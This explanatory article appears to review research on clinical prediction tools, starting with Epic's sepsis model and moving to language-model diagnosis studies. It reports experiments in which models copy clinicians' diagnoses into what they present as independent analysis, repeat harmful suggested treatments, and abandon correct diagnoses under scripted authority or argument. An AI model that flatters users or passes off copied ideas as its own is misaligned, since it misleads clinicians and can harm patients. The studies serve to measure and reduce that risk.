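The models built on bills performed almost as well as the published models, even though a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. gave them only half an hour of data, compared with 24 hours in the published models. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with similar performance may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that developers should have to beat the bill-based models before claiming that their own can guide individual decisions.

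The comparison is suggestive but indirect. It does not show which inputs the full-record models relied on, and those models covered different patients at two hospitals. Whether the results are "close" also depends on how one reads the scale. For deaths, the billing model ranked 11% of patient pairs in the wrong order, more than twice the full-record model's 5%. Demographics and admission details accounted for most of the billing models' performance, and they include facts such as age that do not reflect a doctor's suspicion.

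Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a score prolonging a suspicion after the doctor has dropped it. A doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and the doctor rules the condition out. A model that gives weight to the order may still rate the patient as high risk. A colleague who sees the rating may take it as fresh evidence and investigate further. The software would then have contributed to diagnostic momentum.

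### Epic's reply

Epic had defended the score earlier, after a 2021 test at Michigan in which it had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught a third of sepsis cases at a threshold of six. The company replied, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer cases, and it would not change the AUROC.

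In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model in their own workflows had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trace the 44% to a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes. They warn that staff who are watching for sepsis also record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survive.

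Better evidence for Epic comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the alert. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because an alert that adds nothing to a doctor's suspicion can still speed up treatment if, for example, the doctor orders a culture on a vague suspicion and then gets called away. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics, so the benefit may depend on how a hospital uses the alert.

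### The second version

Epic released a replacement in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. A meta-analysis put the average AUROC of Epic's sepsis model at 0.65, but the company pointed out in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies largely covered its first-generation models.

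The new version does much better at Kamran's test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At the University of Michigan, where the old version's AUROC had fallen to 0.47, the new version's fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The old and new Michigan results are not strictly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently. But Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

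False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The alerts were live during the study, so some may have prompted the orders that helped define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. They used three definitions of sepsis and found an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. Counting only scores from before blood cultures and antibiotics did not change the AUROC under two of the definitions, but those two can date the onset of sepsis from the culture or antibiotic order itself, so the earlier cut-off removed little.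 The third definition, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, is a fairer test because it dates onset from abnormal vital signs and failing organs. Under that definition, the AUROC fell only slightly.

However, under Sepsis-3, the international definition on which Epic trained the new version, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only scores from before the first lactate order were counted. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. A companion measure, which reflects how many flagged patients truly have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the same restriction. This suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so the fall in AUROC may be weak evidence about the role of doctors' suspicion. The new version's inputs still include medicines given and procedures, so clinicians' actions can affect it.

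How testers summarise the scores matters at least as much as where they stop. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the new version on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Boston, without training on local data. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86. The researchers then measured, for each hour of the stay, how well recent scores separated patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours from those who would not. The average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the average AUROC fell to 0.53.

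Tuttle and colleagues argue that the one-score method favours the model. It does not count false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis, and patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours, before many false alarms can occur. Locally trained versions performed better when researchers graded each prediction separately. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within the next four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for the next eight.

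Evidence that the score now saves lives is thin. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared outcomes in 14,254 hospital encounters, after one health system made Epic's model visible to staff, with predictions based on earlier data. All-cause mortality was 1.21%, a third lower than the expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower. Sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those to explain the difference, and something else probably changed as well.

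Whatever the cut-off, the Sepsis-3 results count a patient as a case only if they had a culture and antibiotics, because researchers use those orders as evidence that someone suspected an infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis therefore leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received treatment. If the man's doctors settle on "mechanical back pain" and order neither, he goes into the data as a patient without sepsis, and a low score for him counts as correct.

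## Sixty-one hospital cases with a clinician's opinion attached

Researchers can add a clinician's opinion to a language model's input, or remove it, by editing the text, but it is harder to remove a doctor's orders from a patient's record to see how a risk score would behave without them.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, used 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series in which specialists reason through difficult cases. The team started with 78 records published between January 2024 and January 2026 and dropped 17, mostly because the opening description did not contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. They cut each remaining record off before the first piece of clinical reasoning, leaving a neutral version.

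The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. Some can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the user can set how much, which made 21 configurations in total. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each configuration answered each case 20 times under each of three conditions, for 76,860 answers in all. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the answers, and a clinician who checked samples of its grading found few errors.

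### One patient, three versions

One case involves a young adult with fatigue, pallor and lightheadedness on standing. Blood tests show unusually large red cells and a very high level of LDH, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells. The diagnosis is pernicious anaemia. In this disease, an immune attack on the stomach stops the body from absorbing vitamin B12, which the bone marrow needs to make normal blood cells.

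| | Findings only | With an expert's reasoning | With misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses supplied | None | Viral infection, pernicious anaemia, tick-borne infection, blood cancer, systemic autoimmune disease, immune destruction of red cells | The same list without pernicious anaemia |
| Next steps supplied | None | Vitamin B12 and related blood tests, bone marrow biopsy, tests for autoimmune gastritis | High-dose steroids, broad-spectrum antibiotics, discharge with iron tablets, full-body CT scan |

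A medical student compiled the expert's list from the published discussion and drafted the misleading steps, and an experienced clinician reviewed both. The misleading list represents a doctor who never thought of the right diagnosis. It adds no new wrong diagnosis, so it is a milder test than a referral letter that opens with "mechanical back pain". The misleading next steps are harsher, and some could injure the patient.

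The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's input, and then to combine the two. But the text it received already included the clinician's list, which could therefore affect even the independent analysis.

### The clinician's list in the model's answer

Content steering occurs when a model's answer includes more of a clinician's diagnoses or plans than the model would have produced alone. Some overlap is expected without steering, because a good model and a good doctor will often suggest the same diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with and without the expert's reasoning.

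When the model was given only the findings, 65.8% of its answers shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list. After it had seen that list, 93.5% did. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The model's diagnoses were taken only from the part of the answer it presented as its independent analysis, so a clinician reading that part would see their own ideas presented as the model's.

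The effect varied widely between models. On average, the share of the expert's diagnoses that appeared in an answer rose by 10.6 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting, and by 48.5 points for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3. Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy because a clinician can see when a model agrees but can't easily tell where an unlabelled diagnosis on its list came from.

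The next table gives the percentage of answers that included the correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, for six of the configurations.

| Configuration | Findings only | Expert reasoning | Misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% | 27% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 45% | 87% | 27% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83% | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 74% | 95% | 71% |
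| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 79% | 88% | 79% |

Expert reasoning raised this measure in all 21 configurations, by an average of 20.4 points. Misleading reasoning lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21. Four configurations (GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3, Qwen3 without reasoning and GPT-5 without reasoning) accounted for about three-fifths of the total loss, and the other 17 lost an average of 2.6 points. Price was a poor guide to the size of the loss. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning had a similar cost per word, but GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost none.

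More reasoning helped in some model families. For the version of GPT-5 with adjustable reasoning, the loss shrank from about 5.5 points at the minimal setting to 1.7 at the high setting. The Claude and Gemini 3 Pro models showed no clear trend. Claude did slightly worse with a very small reasoning allowance than with none, though the differences were only about two points.

### How much of the gain is copying

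The 20.4-point gain is difficult to interpret because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could include it every time by copying the whole list. In the anaemia case, the expert's next steps also reveal the answer, since a doctor who orders vitamin B12 and gastritis tests is clearly considering pernicious anaemia. The expert and misleading lists differ only by the correct diagnosis, yet GPT-4o included it in 92% of answers with the expert input and 27% with the misleading input.

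Copying also helps explain the harm. The instructions asked for three to seven diagnoses, so five copied from the clinician leave little room for one the clinician missed. GPT-4o found the correct diagnosis more than half the time on its own, but omitted it in about half of those cases after reading notes from a clinician who had missed it.

Ranking the correct diagnosis first is a stricter measure, because the expert did not indicate which diagnosis on the list was right. All 21 configurations ranked it first more often after expert input. Some of the gain may therefore reflect real judgement, although the expert's choice of tests could have hinted at the answer. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of answers but put it first in only 36.3%. The researchers also asked each model to choose a single diagnosis after seeing the expert's reasoning, and even the best configuration chose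 correctly in only 68.0% of runs. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish reasoning from copying.

### Harmful steps and a majority vote

The misleading input contained 259 next steps across the 61 cases. Clinicians rated the harm each step could cause on a World Health Organization scale. Two of them independently rated 114 of the steps and agreed on 78%. Where they disagreed, the team used the more severe rating. The clinicians judged 13 steps harmless, leaving 246. The published percentages imply that 27 of these were in the worst category, meaning they could cause or hasten death.

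Lopez and colleagues counted a harmful step as repeated if it appeared in any of a model's 20 answers to a case. They then tried a filter that a hospital could build itself, which asks the model the same question 20 times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The figures are averages over the 21 configurations.

| Possible harm | Steps | Repeated at least once in 20 answers | Left after the filter |
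|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Most models repeated the more dangerous steps less often, but GPT-4o's rate changed little with severity. It repeated about 90% of both the mild and the severe steps, and 21 of the 27 potentially fatal ones. Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning repeated three of those 27.

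These percentages overstate what a clinician who asks once would see. If a model includes a harmful step in one answer out of ten, that step has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers (1 − 0.9^20). The majority filter removes the step almost every time, but part of that improvement comes from using "at least once" as the baseline instead of a single answer. The percentages also include steps that the model might have suggested unprompted. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mild steps at least once, but its average answer included at most half a percentage point more of the clinician's harmful steps with the opinion attached than with the findings alone.

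The team's grading of next steps makes the copying look more hidden than it was. The grader read the whole answer, including the combined plan that the instructions asked for, in which the model was supposed to label the source of each item and criticise the clinician's suggestions. A harmful step that remains in that plan is still dangerous, but the clinician may be able to see that they suggested it.

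The filter also discards good advice. On average, it kept 73.1% of the 214 helpful steps the expert had supplied and removed 20.5%, while the models never adopted the rest. It kept only 51% to 55% for the Gemini models, which copied least. The filter was weakest on the models that copied the most harmful steps, because they repeated those steps consistently. After filtering, GPT-4o still recommended eight of the 27 potentially fatal steps and LLaMA 3.3 recommended nine, although ten configurations recommended none.

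The experiment tested the expert's good steps and misleading steps in separate conditions. A real doctor's plan usually mixes the two, and the experiment did not measure how well the filter would separate them.

### When the clinician argues back

The other main experiment continued the conversations in which the model had seen the expert's reasoning and listed the correct diagnosis. The researchers asked the model for its single most likely diagnosis and then challenged it.

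If the model had wrongly chosen aplastic anaemia, for example, the scripted clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, pernicious anaemia. Lopez and colleagues use "corrigibility" for the proportion of wrong answers that models changed to the correct one, which is the rate of helpful switches. If the model had chosen correctly, the clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis, such as cold agglutinin disease, in which antibodies destroy red cells at low temperatures. Resilience is the proportion of correct answers that models kept, so the rate of harmful switches is 100% minus resilience.

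The clinician gave five reasons each time, using the patient's own results. For cold agglutinin disease, these included the high LDH and a mildly enlarged spleen. Such arguments add no findings but can misdescribe existing ones. In the scripted argument for cold agglutinin disease, the clinician describes the platelets as preserved, but in another for a different wrong diagnosis in the same patient, the clinician describes all the blood cell types as low. Some harmful switches may therefore have come from a false account of the record as well as from the clinician's opinion.

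| Configuration | Helpful switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o adopted almost any diagnosis the clinician argued for, so a doctor can't use their agreement to judge who is right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3 mostly kept their first answer, even when it was wrong and the clinician gave five good reasons to change it. In GPT-5, reasoning raised resilience from 54.3% to 93.8% but cut corrigibility from 86.4% to 26.3%.

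Whether GPT-5 is safer with or without reasoning depends on how often the clinician is right. Suppose the model and a clinician disagree, exactly one of them is correct, and the model is correct in a share m of these disagreements. After the argument, the model is right with probability 0.543m + 0.864(1 − m) without reasoning and 0.938m + 0.263(1 − m) with it. The two are equal when m is about 0.60. If the model is right in more than 60% of disagreements, it does better with reasoning, because it then changes its answer less often. With a specialist who is usually right when the two disagree, it does better without reasoning. The rates come from difficult published cases, so the 60% is only an illustration.

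A model can also make more helpful switches and fewer harmful ones by responding to the quality of the argument. The gap between the two rates roughly measures this. It is 3 points for GPT-4o, 20 for GPT-5 with reasoning and 41 for GPT-5 without. On this measure, GPT-5 was worse at telling good arguments from bad when it used reasoning, although the two rates come from different sets of answers and the cases a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

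The amount of reasoning may not be the cause, because the "no reasoning" results came from a separate chat version of GPT-5, which OpenAI may have trained differently. The reasoning version's four settings, from minimal to high, gave almost the same results, with helpful switches between 26.3% and 27.5% and harmful ones between 5.6% and 7.3%. Turning up the setting would have given a hospital some protection against misleading lists of diagnoses, but would have changed little in an argument.

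In 20 of the 21 configurations, a wrong diagnosis that the published experts had found hard to dismiss caused more harmful switches than a less plausible one. When the suggested diagnosis was one that no experienced clinician would have listed, GPT-4o still switched to it 78.5% of the time.

Giving reasons had opposite effects in different model families. GPT-5 without reasoning made a harmful switch in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis, and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the rates were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude finds the flaws in an explicit argument but treats a bare assertion as authoritative. They did not test this explanation, but yielding to a bare assertion is close to the definition of sycophancy.

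All these rates count only complete changes of diagnosis. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, similarly does not count a model as giving in if it only softens its tone or adds caveats. Both measures could therefore miss a model that keeps the right diagnosis but expresses less confidence in it, which might be enough for a doctor to overrule it.

### Telling the model that the clinician is unsure

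Lopez and colleagues tested two wording changes, separately and together, on GPT-4o, the model that misleading input had harmed most. The first changed the standing instructions to describe the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to errors. The second added a statement to the clinician's text that began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked the model not to let that reasoning affect its conclusions.

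The statement of uncertainty accounted for most of the improvement. After misleading input, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 42.1% of answers with the statement and 26.8% without it. This recovered about half of the loss from the 56.6% it scored on the findings alone. Adding the new instructions raised the figure only to 42.6%. With expert input, GPT-4o still included the correct diagnosis about 91% of the time, but ranked it first slightly less often (33.5%, down from 36.3%).

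The remedies worked best against weak arguments. When the clinician merely asserted a plausible wrong diagnosis, the rate of harmful switches fell from 64.5% to 29.4% with the statement and to 15.8% with both changes. When the clinician gave five reasons, it fell from 97.0% to 85.4% and 75.7%. Even with both changes, the model then abandoned a correct diagnosis about three times out of four, which is too often for it to serve as a safeguard.

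The paper also reports large drops in harmful next steps. Averaged over the three remedies, GPT-4o repeated 36.6% of the severe steps, down from 90.2%, and 33.3% of the potentially fatal ones, down from 77.8%. These results need more caution because, in the published prompts, the "uncertain" version of the misleading input for the anaemia case mistakenly contains the expert's diagnoses and safe next steps. The team is very unlikely to have used the expert's diagnoses throughout, because GPT-4o would then have scored about 91%, not 42%. But if the team used the safe next steps, the model had fewer harmful ones to repeat, and uncertainty would not explain some of the drop.

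It is also unclear whether the remedies work on other models. The methods section describes tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the results cover only GPT-4o. A model that already resists arguments might become harder to correct if its user also expresses doubt.

In practice, a doctor also has to feel uncertain to say so, and an anchored doctor often doesn't. The senior physician who insisted on heart failure on day three would have had no reason to add the statement. A hospital could attach it to every request automatically, but the model might then discount good advice too. Lopez and colleagues would prefer that the software ask clinicians how sure they are. For models that are very easily swayed, they also recommend getting the model's list of diagnoses before the clinician shares any.

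### What real doctors had written

Scripted clinicians may be more or less misleading than real ones. Lopez and colleagues therefore also used notes from 28 clinicians in an earlier trial, which Everett, Bunning and colleagues describe in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The clinicians had worked on six unpublished cases based on real patients and had written 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps. In 25 of these sets, the clinician had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. The researchers gave those 25 sets to GPT-4o unchanged, 20 times each.

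| Case | Clinicians who missed the diagnosis | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o after reading their notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 of 12 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 of 23 | 100% | Not tested |
| 4 | 4 of 12 | 100% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 2 of 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 9 of 14 | 90.0% | 2.2% |

Pooled over the 25 sets of notes, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 96% of answers on its own and in 61% after reading the notes. This 35-point drop is larger than the 30-point drop on the journal cases, so the tests with scripted clinicians do not seem to have overestimated the danger for this model.

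Case 6 accounts for nine-tenths of the lost answers. Most of the doctors had missed its diagnosis, so the model could have been valuable there, but its accuracy fell from nine in ten to almost zero once it read their notes. Most doctors also missed the diagnosis in case 2, yet their notes had no effect on the model. Six cases are too few to explain the difference. Some diagnoses may be so easy for the model that no note can change its answer, in which case an average over many easy cases would hide the problem.

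### Published cases and older models

The journal cases involve unusual patients with instructive diagnoses, and a quarter of the cases are infections. Common illnesses make up far more of the cases on an ordinary ward, where a doctor's first diagnosis is more often right and following it does less harm. The scripted clinicians' arguments were also short and tidy. The experiment did not measure what doctors did with the answers.

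Some models may have been trained on the published cases. Lopez and colleagues could check this for 17 configurations by comparing cases published before and after each model's training data ended. They found no consistent advantage on the older cases, but in their figures misleading input lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on the older cases and 5.6 points on the newer ones. Memorization could explain this difference, since a model trained on the solution should be harder to mislead. But models that had memorized the older cases should also have done better on them when given the findings alone, and on average they did not. The newer cases may instead have been easier to get wrong after a bad hint. Under either explanation, the 5.4-point average may understate the risk for a patient whose case was not in any model's training data.

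The same check affects the comparison between models. All 61 cases appeared after the training data of GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 ended, so neither model could have memorized any of them. That could explain some of their poor results but not most, because none of the 17 configurations lost more than 12 points on cases that appeared after its training data ended.

The team ran its tests around December 2025, and the main developers have since replaced these models. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on their successors. Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, in medical models that read images, errors from deferring to users were only weakly related to a model's size or diagnostic accuracy.

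*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) compared 12 models on the same clinical facts told in a clinician's voice and in other voices, including a patient's. All 12 were less accurate when the account was not in the clinician's voice. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the researchers did not detect a smaller drop in accuracy among them. When models first rewrote the account as a clinician would and then reasoned from that version, the drop halved and accuracy rose. If the same approach were used on a doctor's referral letter, the rewrite would have to leave out the doctor's diagnosis, because otherwise "mechanical back pain" would still be at the top of the new version.

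## The same message from a doctor, a neighbour or a relative

Lopez and colleagues always attributed the misleading opinion to a clinician, so their results can't show whether a model follows any diagnosis in its input or gives extra weight to a doctor's. A neighbour and a family doctor could both tell the man with back pain that he has strained a muscle, and neither remark would change his temperature or his blood results.

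Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, compared advice from clinicians and neighbours on 1,035 cases from five sets of medical questions. The largest, with 600 cases, was MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam. The researchers gave a model the findings over several turns of a conversation and asked for one diagnosis, without offering options. They then presented a wrong diagnosis, fixed in advance for each case, and asked the model to reconsider. One version of the message attributed this diagnosis to several experienced clinicians, and the other to several neighbours with no medical training. Neither version added a finding. The model could decline to give a diagnosis before or after the advice, but declining counted as a wrong answer.

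The table gives the percentage of correct final answers across all cases. The first three models are general-purpose and the other four are medical.

| Model | No advice | Wrong advice from neighbours | Wrong advice from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% |
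| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% |
| Med42-8B | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% |

On the MedQA cases alone, average accuracy was 29.8% after the clinicians' advice and 51.5% after the neighbours'. Averaged over the seven models and all the cases, the neighbours' advice lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points compared with no advice, while the clinicians' advice lowered it by about 24.

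Harmful switches caused most of the loss. After the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini changed 116 correct diagnoses to wrong ones and declined to answer in another 43 cases it had first got right. After the neighbours' advice, the counts were 15 and 5. Med42-8B made a harmful switch in 37.3% of all cases, or more than three-quarters of those it had first got right. In five of the seven models, at least 87% of the harmful switches were to the diagnosis the clinicians had suggested.

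The two messages also differed in wording. The clinicians had "independently reviewed this case" and "concluded" what was wrong, whereas the neighbours "agreed that they think" they knew what was wrong. Fang and colleagues ran a control on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source, keeping the earlier conversation and the wording of the advice the same. Final accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians as the source and 71.8% with neighbours. That 6.9-point gap is about half of the 14.1-point gap in the main test, so the speaker's identity matters, and the firmer wording probably explains much of the rest. The researchers did not run this control on the medical models, where the gaps were far larger.

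On MedQA, the gap between the two speakers was 20.2 to 37.7 points in the medical models and 4.5 to 14.5 points in the general-purpose ones. MedGemma-1.5-4B and Qwen3-4B are about the same size and scored about the same without advice, but the clinicians' message lowered MedGemma's score by 24 points and Qwen3's by 8. Medical training may teach a model that clinicians' conclusions are usually right. Fang and colleagues could not test this because they did not compare the same model before and after medical training.

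The accuracy figures are probably too high. GPT-5-mini graded the answers that simple text matching could not settle, and two doctors who checked a sample confirmed only 69% of the matches it had accepted. All the scores fell with text matching alone, but every model still did worse after advice from the clinicians than after advice from the neighbours.

### Five clinicians who disagree

Fang and colleagues also described panels of five clinicians in which one to four supported the correct diagnosis and the rest supported the wrong one. Naming the correct diagnosis helps in itself, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The seven models averaged 76.9% on the original multiple-choice questions and 57.0% without the options. A control on three models separated the effect of naming the diagnosis from the effect of the votes.

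| Advice | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the wrong diagnosis | 59.4% | 41.9% | 9.8% |
| Names both, without votes | 82.9% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| One of five supports the correct diagnosis | 62.4% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| Two of five | 74.4% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| Three of five | 83.2% | 49.9% | 83.8% |
| Four of five | 90.0% | 55.7% | 91.6% |

All three models responded to the votes, but to very different degrees. Med42-8B was right about 20% of the time when one clinician supported the correct diagnosis and 92% when four did, so its answer depended mostly on the vote. Qwen3-4B's accuracy changed by only 12 percentage points.

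The format of the votes could also matter. On 200 cases, the researchers replaced the one-sentence summary with five separate statements, one from each clinician. GPT-5-mini scored about the same either way, but Qwen3.8-27B was right 46.0% of the time when a summary gave four votes to the wrong diagnosis and 63.8% when the same five clinicians spoke separately.

A small test on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 suggests that stronger models are also affected. On 50 cases, the model scored 84% without advice, 76% after wrong advice from the neighbours and 68% after wrong advice from the clinicians. The last two scores differ by only four cases. When four of the five clinicians were right, the model scored 96%.

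### When a model should defer

Trusting an experienced clinician more than a neighbour is reasonable. The comparison between the two used only wrong advice, so a model that sensibly deferred to doctors would do badly on it. Whether deferring is sensible depends on how confident the model already is and how often the doctor is right.

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the man has a spinal abscess (A) and gives a muscle strain (B) the remaining 20%. A doctor who is right with probability r, whichever of the two he has, says it is a strain. The likelihood ratio of that opinion is r/(1 − r), so the odds of a strain become

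(0.2/0.8) × r/(1 − r).

These odds exceed 1, making a strain the likelier diagnosis, only when r is above 0.8, meaning the doctor is right more than 80% of the time. If the doctor is right 90% of the time, the probability of a strain rises from 20% to 69%. If the doctor is right 70% of the time, it rises to 37%, so the model should keep its first answer but with less confidence. The scan is still needed even with the more accurate doctor, because the probability of an abscess is 31%.

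This calculation assumes that the doctor's mistakes are independent of the model's, given what the man really has. That is unlikely if both have read the same letter. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time overall, but most doctors mistake abscesses like this man's for strains. Among patients with his findings, the doctor diagnoses a strain in 90% of those who have one and in 60% of those who have an abscess. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, instead of the 9 we would calculate from the doctor's overall accuracy, and the probability of a strain rises only from 20% to 27%.

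A doctor's interpretation would add nothing for a model that had already drawn every inference the findings support. Real models miss some inferences, so a good doctor's interpretation still helps. It helps more if the doctor examined the man in ways the letter doesn't mention, such as pressing on his spine or watching him walk.

The clinicians' message in the experiment presents their opinions as largely independent. If a model took it to mean that three clinicians had each reached the diagnosis separately, and each was right 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, which would raise the probability of the diagnosis from 20% to 76%. But "independently" in the message most naturally means independently of one another. The clinicians had reviewed the same case as the model, so misleading findings could have led them all to the same wrong diagnosis.

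Some of the switches may therefore have been reasonable, but the overall pattern is hard to explain as careful weighing of evidence. A model that is usually right has less reason to defer, yet MedGemma-27B, which scored 61% without advice, dropped 36 points with the clinicians' advice, while GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 56%, dropped only 6. Careful weighing also wouldn't explain why Qwen3.8-27B gained 18 points when the same five votes were presented as separate statements. However, overall accuracy is only a rough guide to how sure a model should be about a particular patient, and the researchers did not ask for probabilities, so their results don't show whether any single switch was justified.

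Deferring to the doctor can also undermine the model's value as a second opinion, even when it makes the model's answer more accurate, because the doctor ends up counting their own view twice.

### Expert opinions in exam questions

Researchers had found a similar pattern in older models. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, a test that adds one sentence to each of 1,273 questions from the US licensing exam. The sentence supports a wrong answer in one of seven ways, such as stating that most of the model's colleagues believe that answer, that the patient is convinced of it, or that the model itself was confident of it at first.

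The colleagues' opinions lowered the performance of the six models most, by an average of 24.9%. The model's own supposed confidence lowered it least, by 8.1%, and the patient's conviction lowered it by somewhere between 8.1% and 12.9%. GPT-4, the strongest of the six, was affected least and gained most from a warning. It scored 62.7% after a sentence claiming that doctors usually give the wrong answer, and a short reminder about that bias raised its score to 72.0%, close to its normal 72.7%.

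Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran a similar test on radiology questions. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal the study appeared in, describes it in *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*. The researchers gave ten models 200 text questions and 200 with images, each with four possible answers. An authority prompt added a confident, expert-sounding statement. An anchoring prompt added a prominent but misleading fact, and a complexity prompt suggested that the more sophisticated answer was better.

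| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On the text questions, the authority prompt lowered scores by 21.1 points and the anchoring prompt by 4.4. Dietrich thinks training rewards models for following confident phrasing, so they treat it as a sign that a statement is correct. The study did not test this explanation. The prompts differed in content as well as in how authoritative they sounded, so this comparison isolates the effect of authority less well than the control on GPT-5-mini that changed only the speaker.

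All three prompts pushed accuracy on the image questions below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the models must have been choosing the wrong answers that the prompts favoured. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that misleading language can override what is in the image. The models were also less reliable on images to begin with, and accepting outside advice makes more sense when an answer is less certain. But radiologists are likely to want help with the images that are hard to read.

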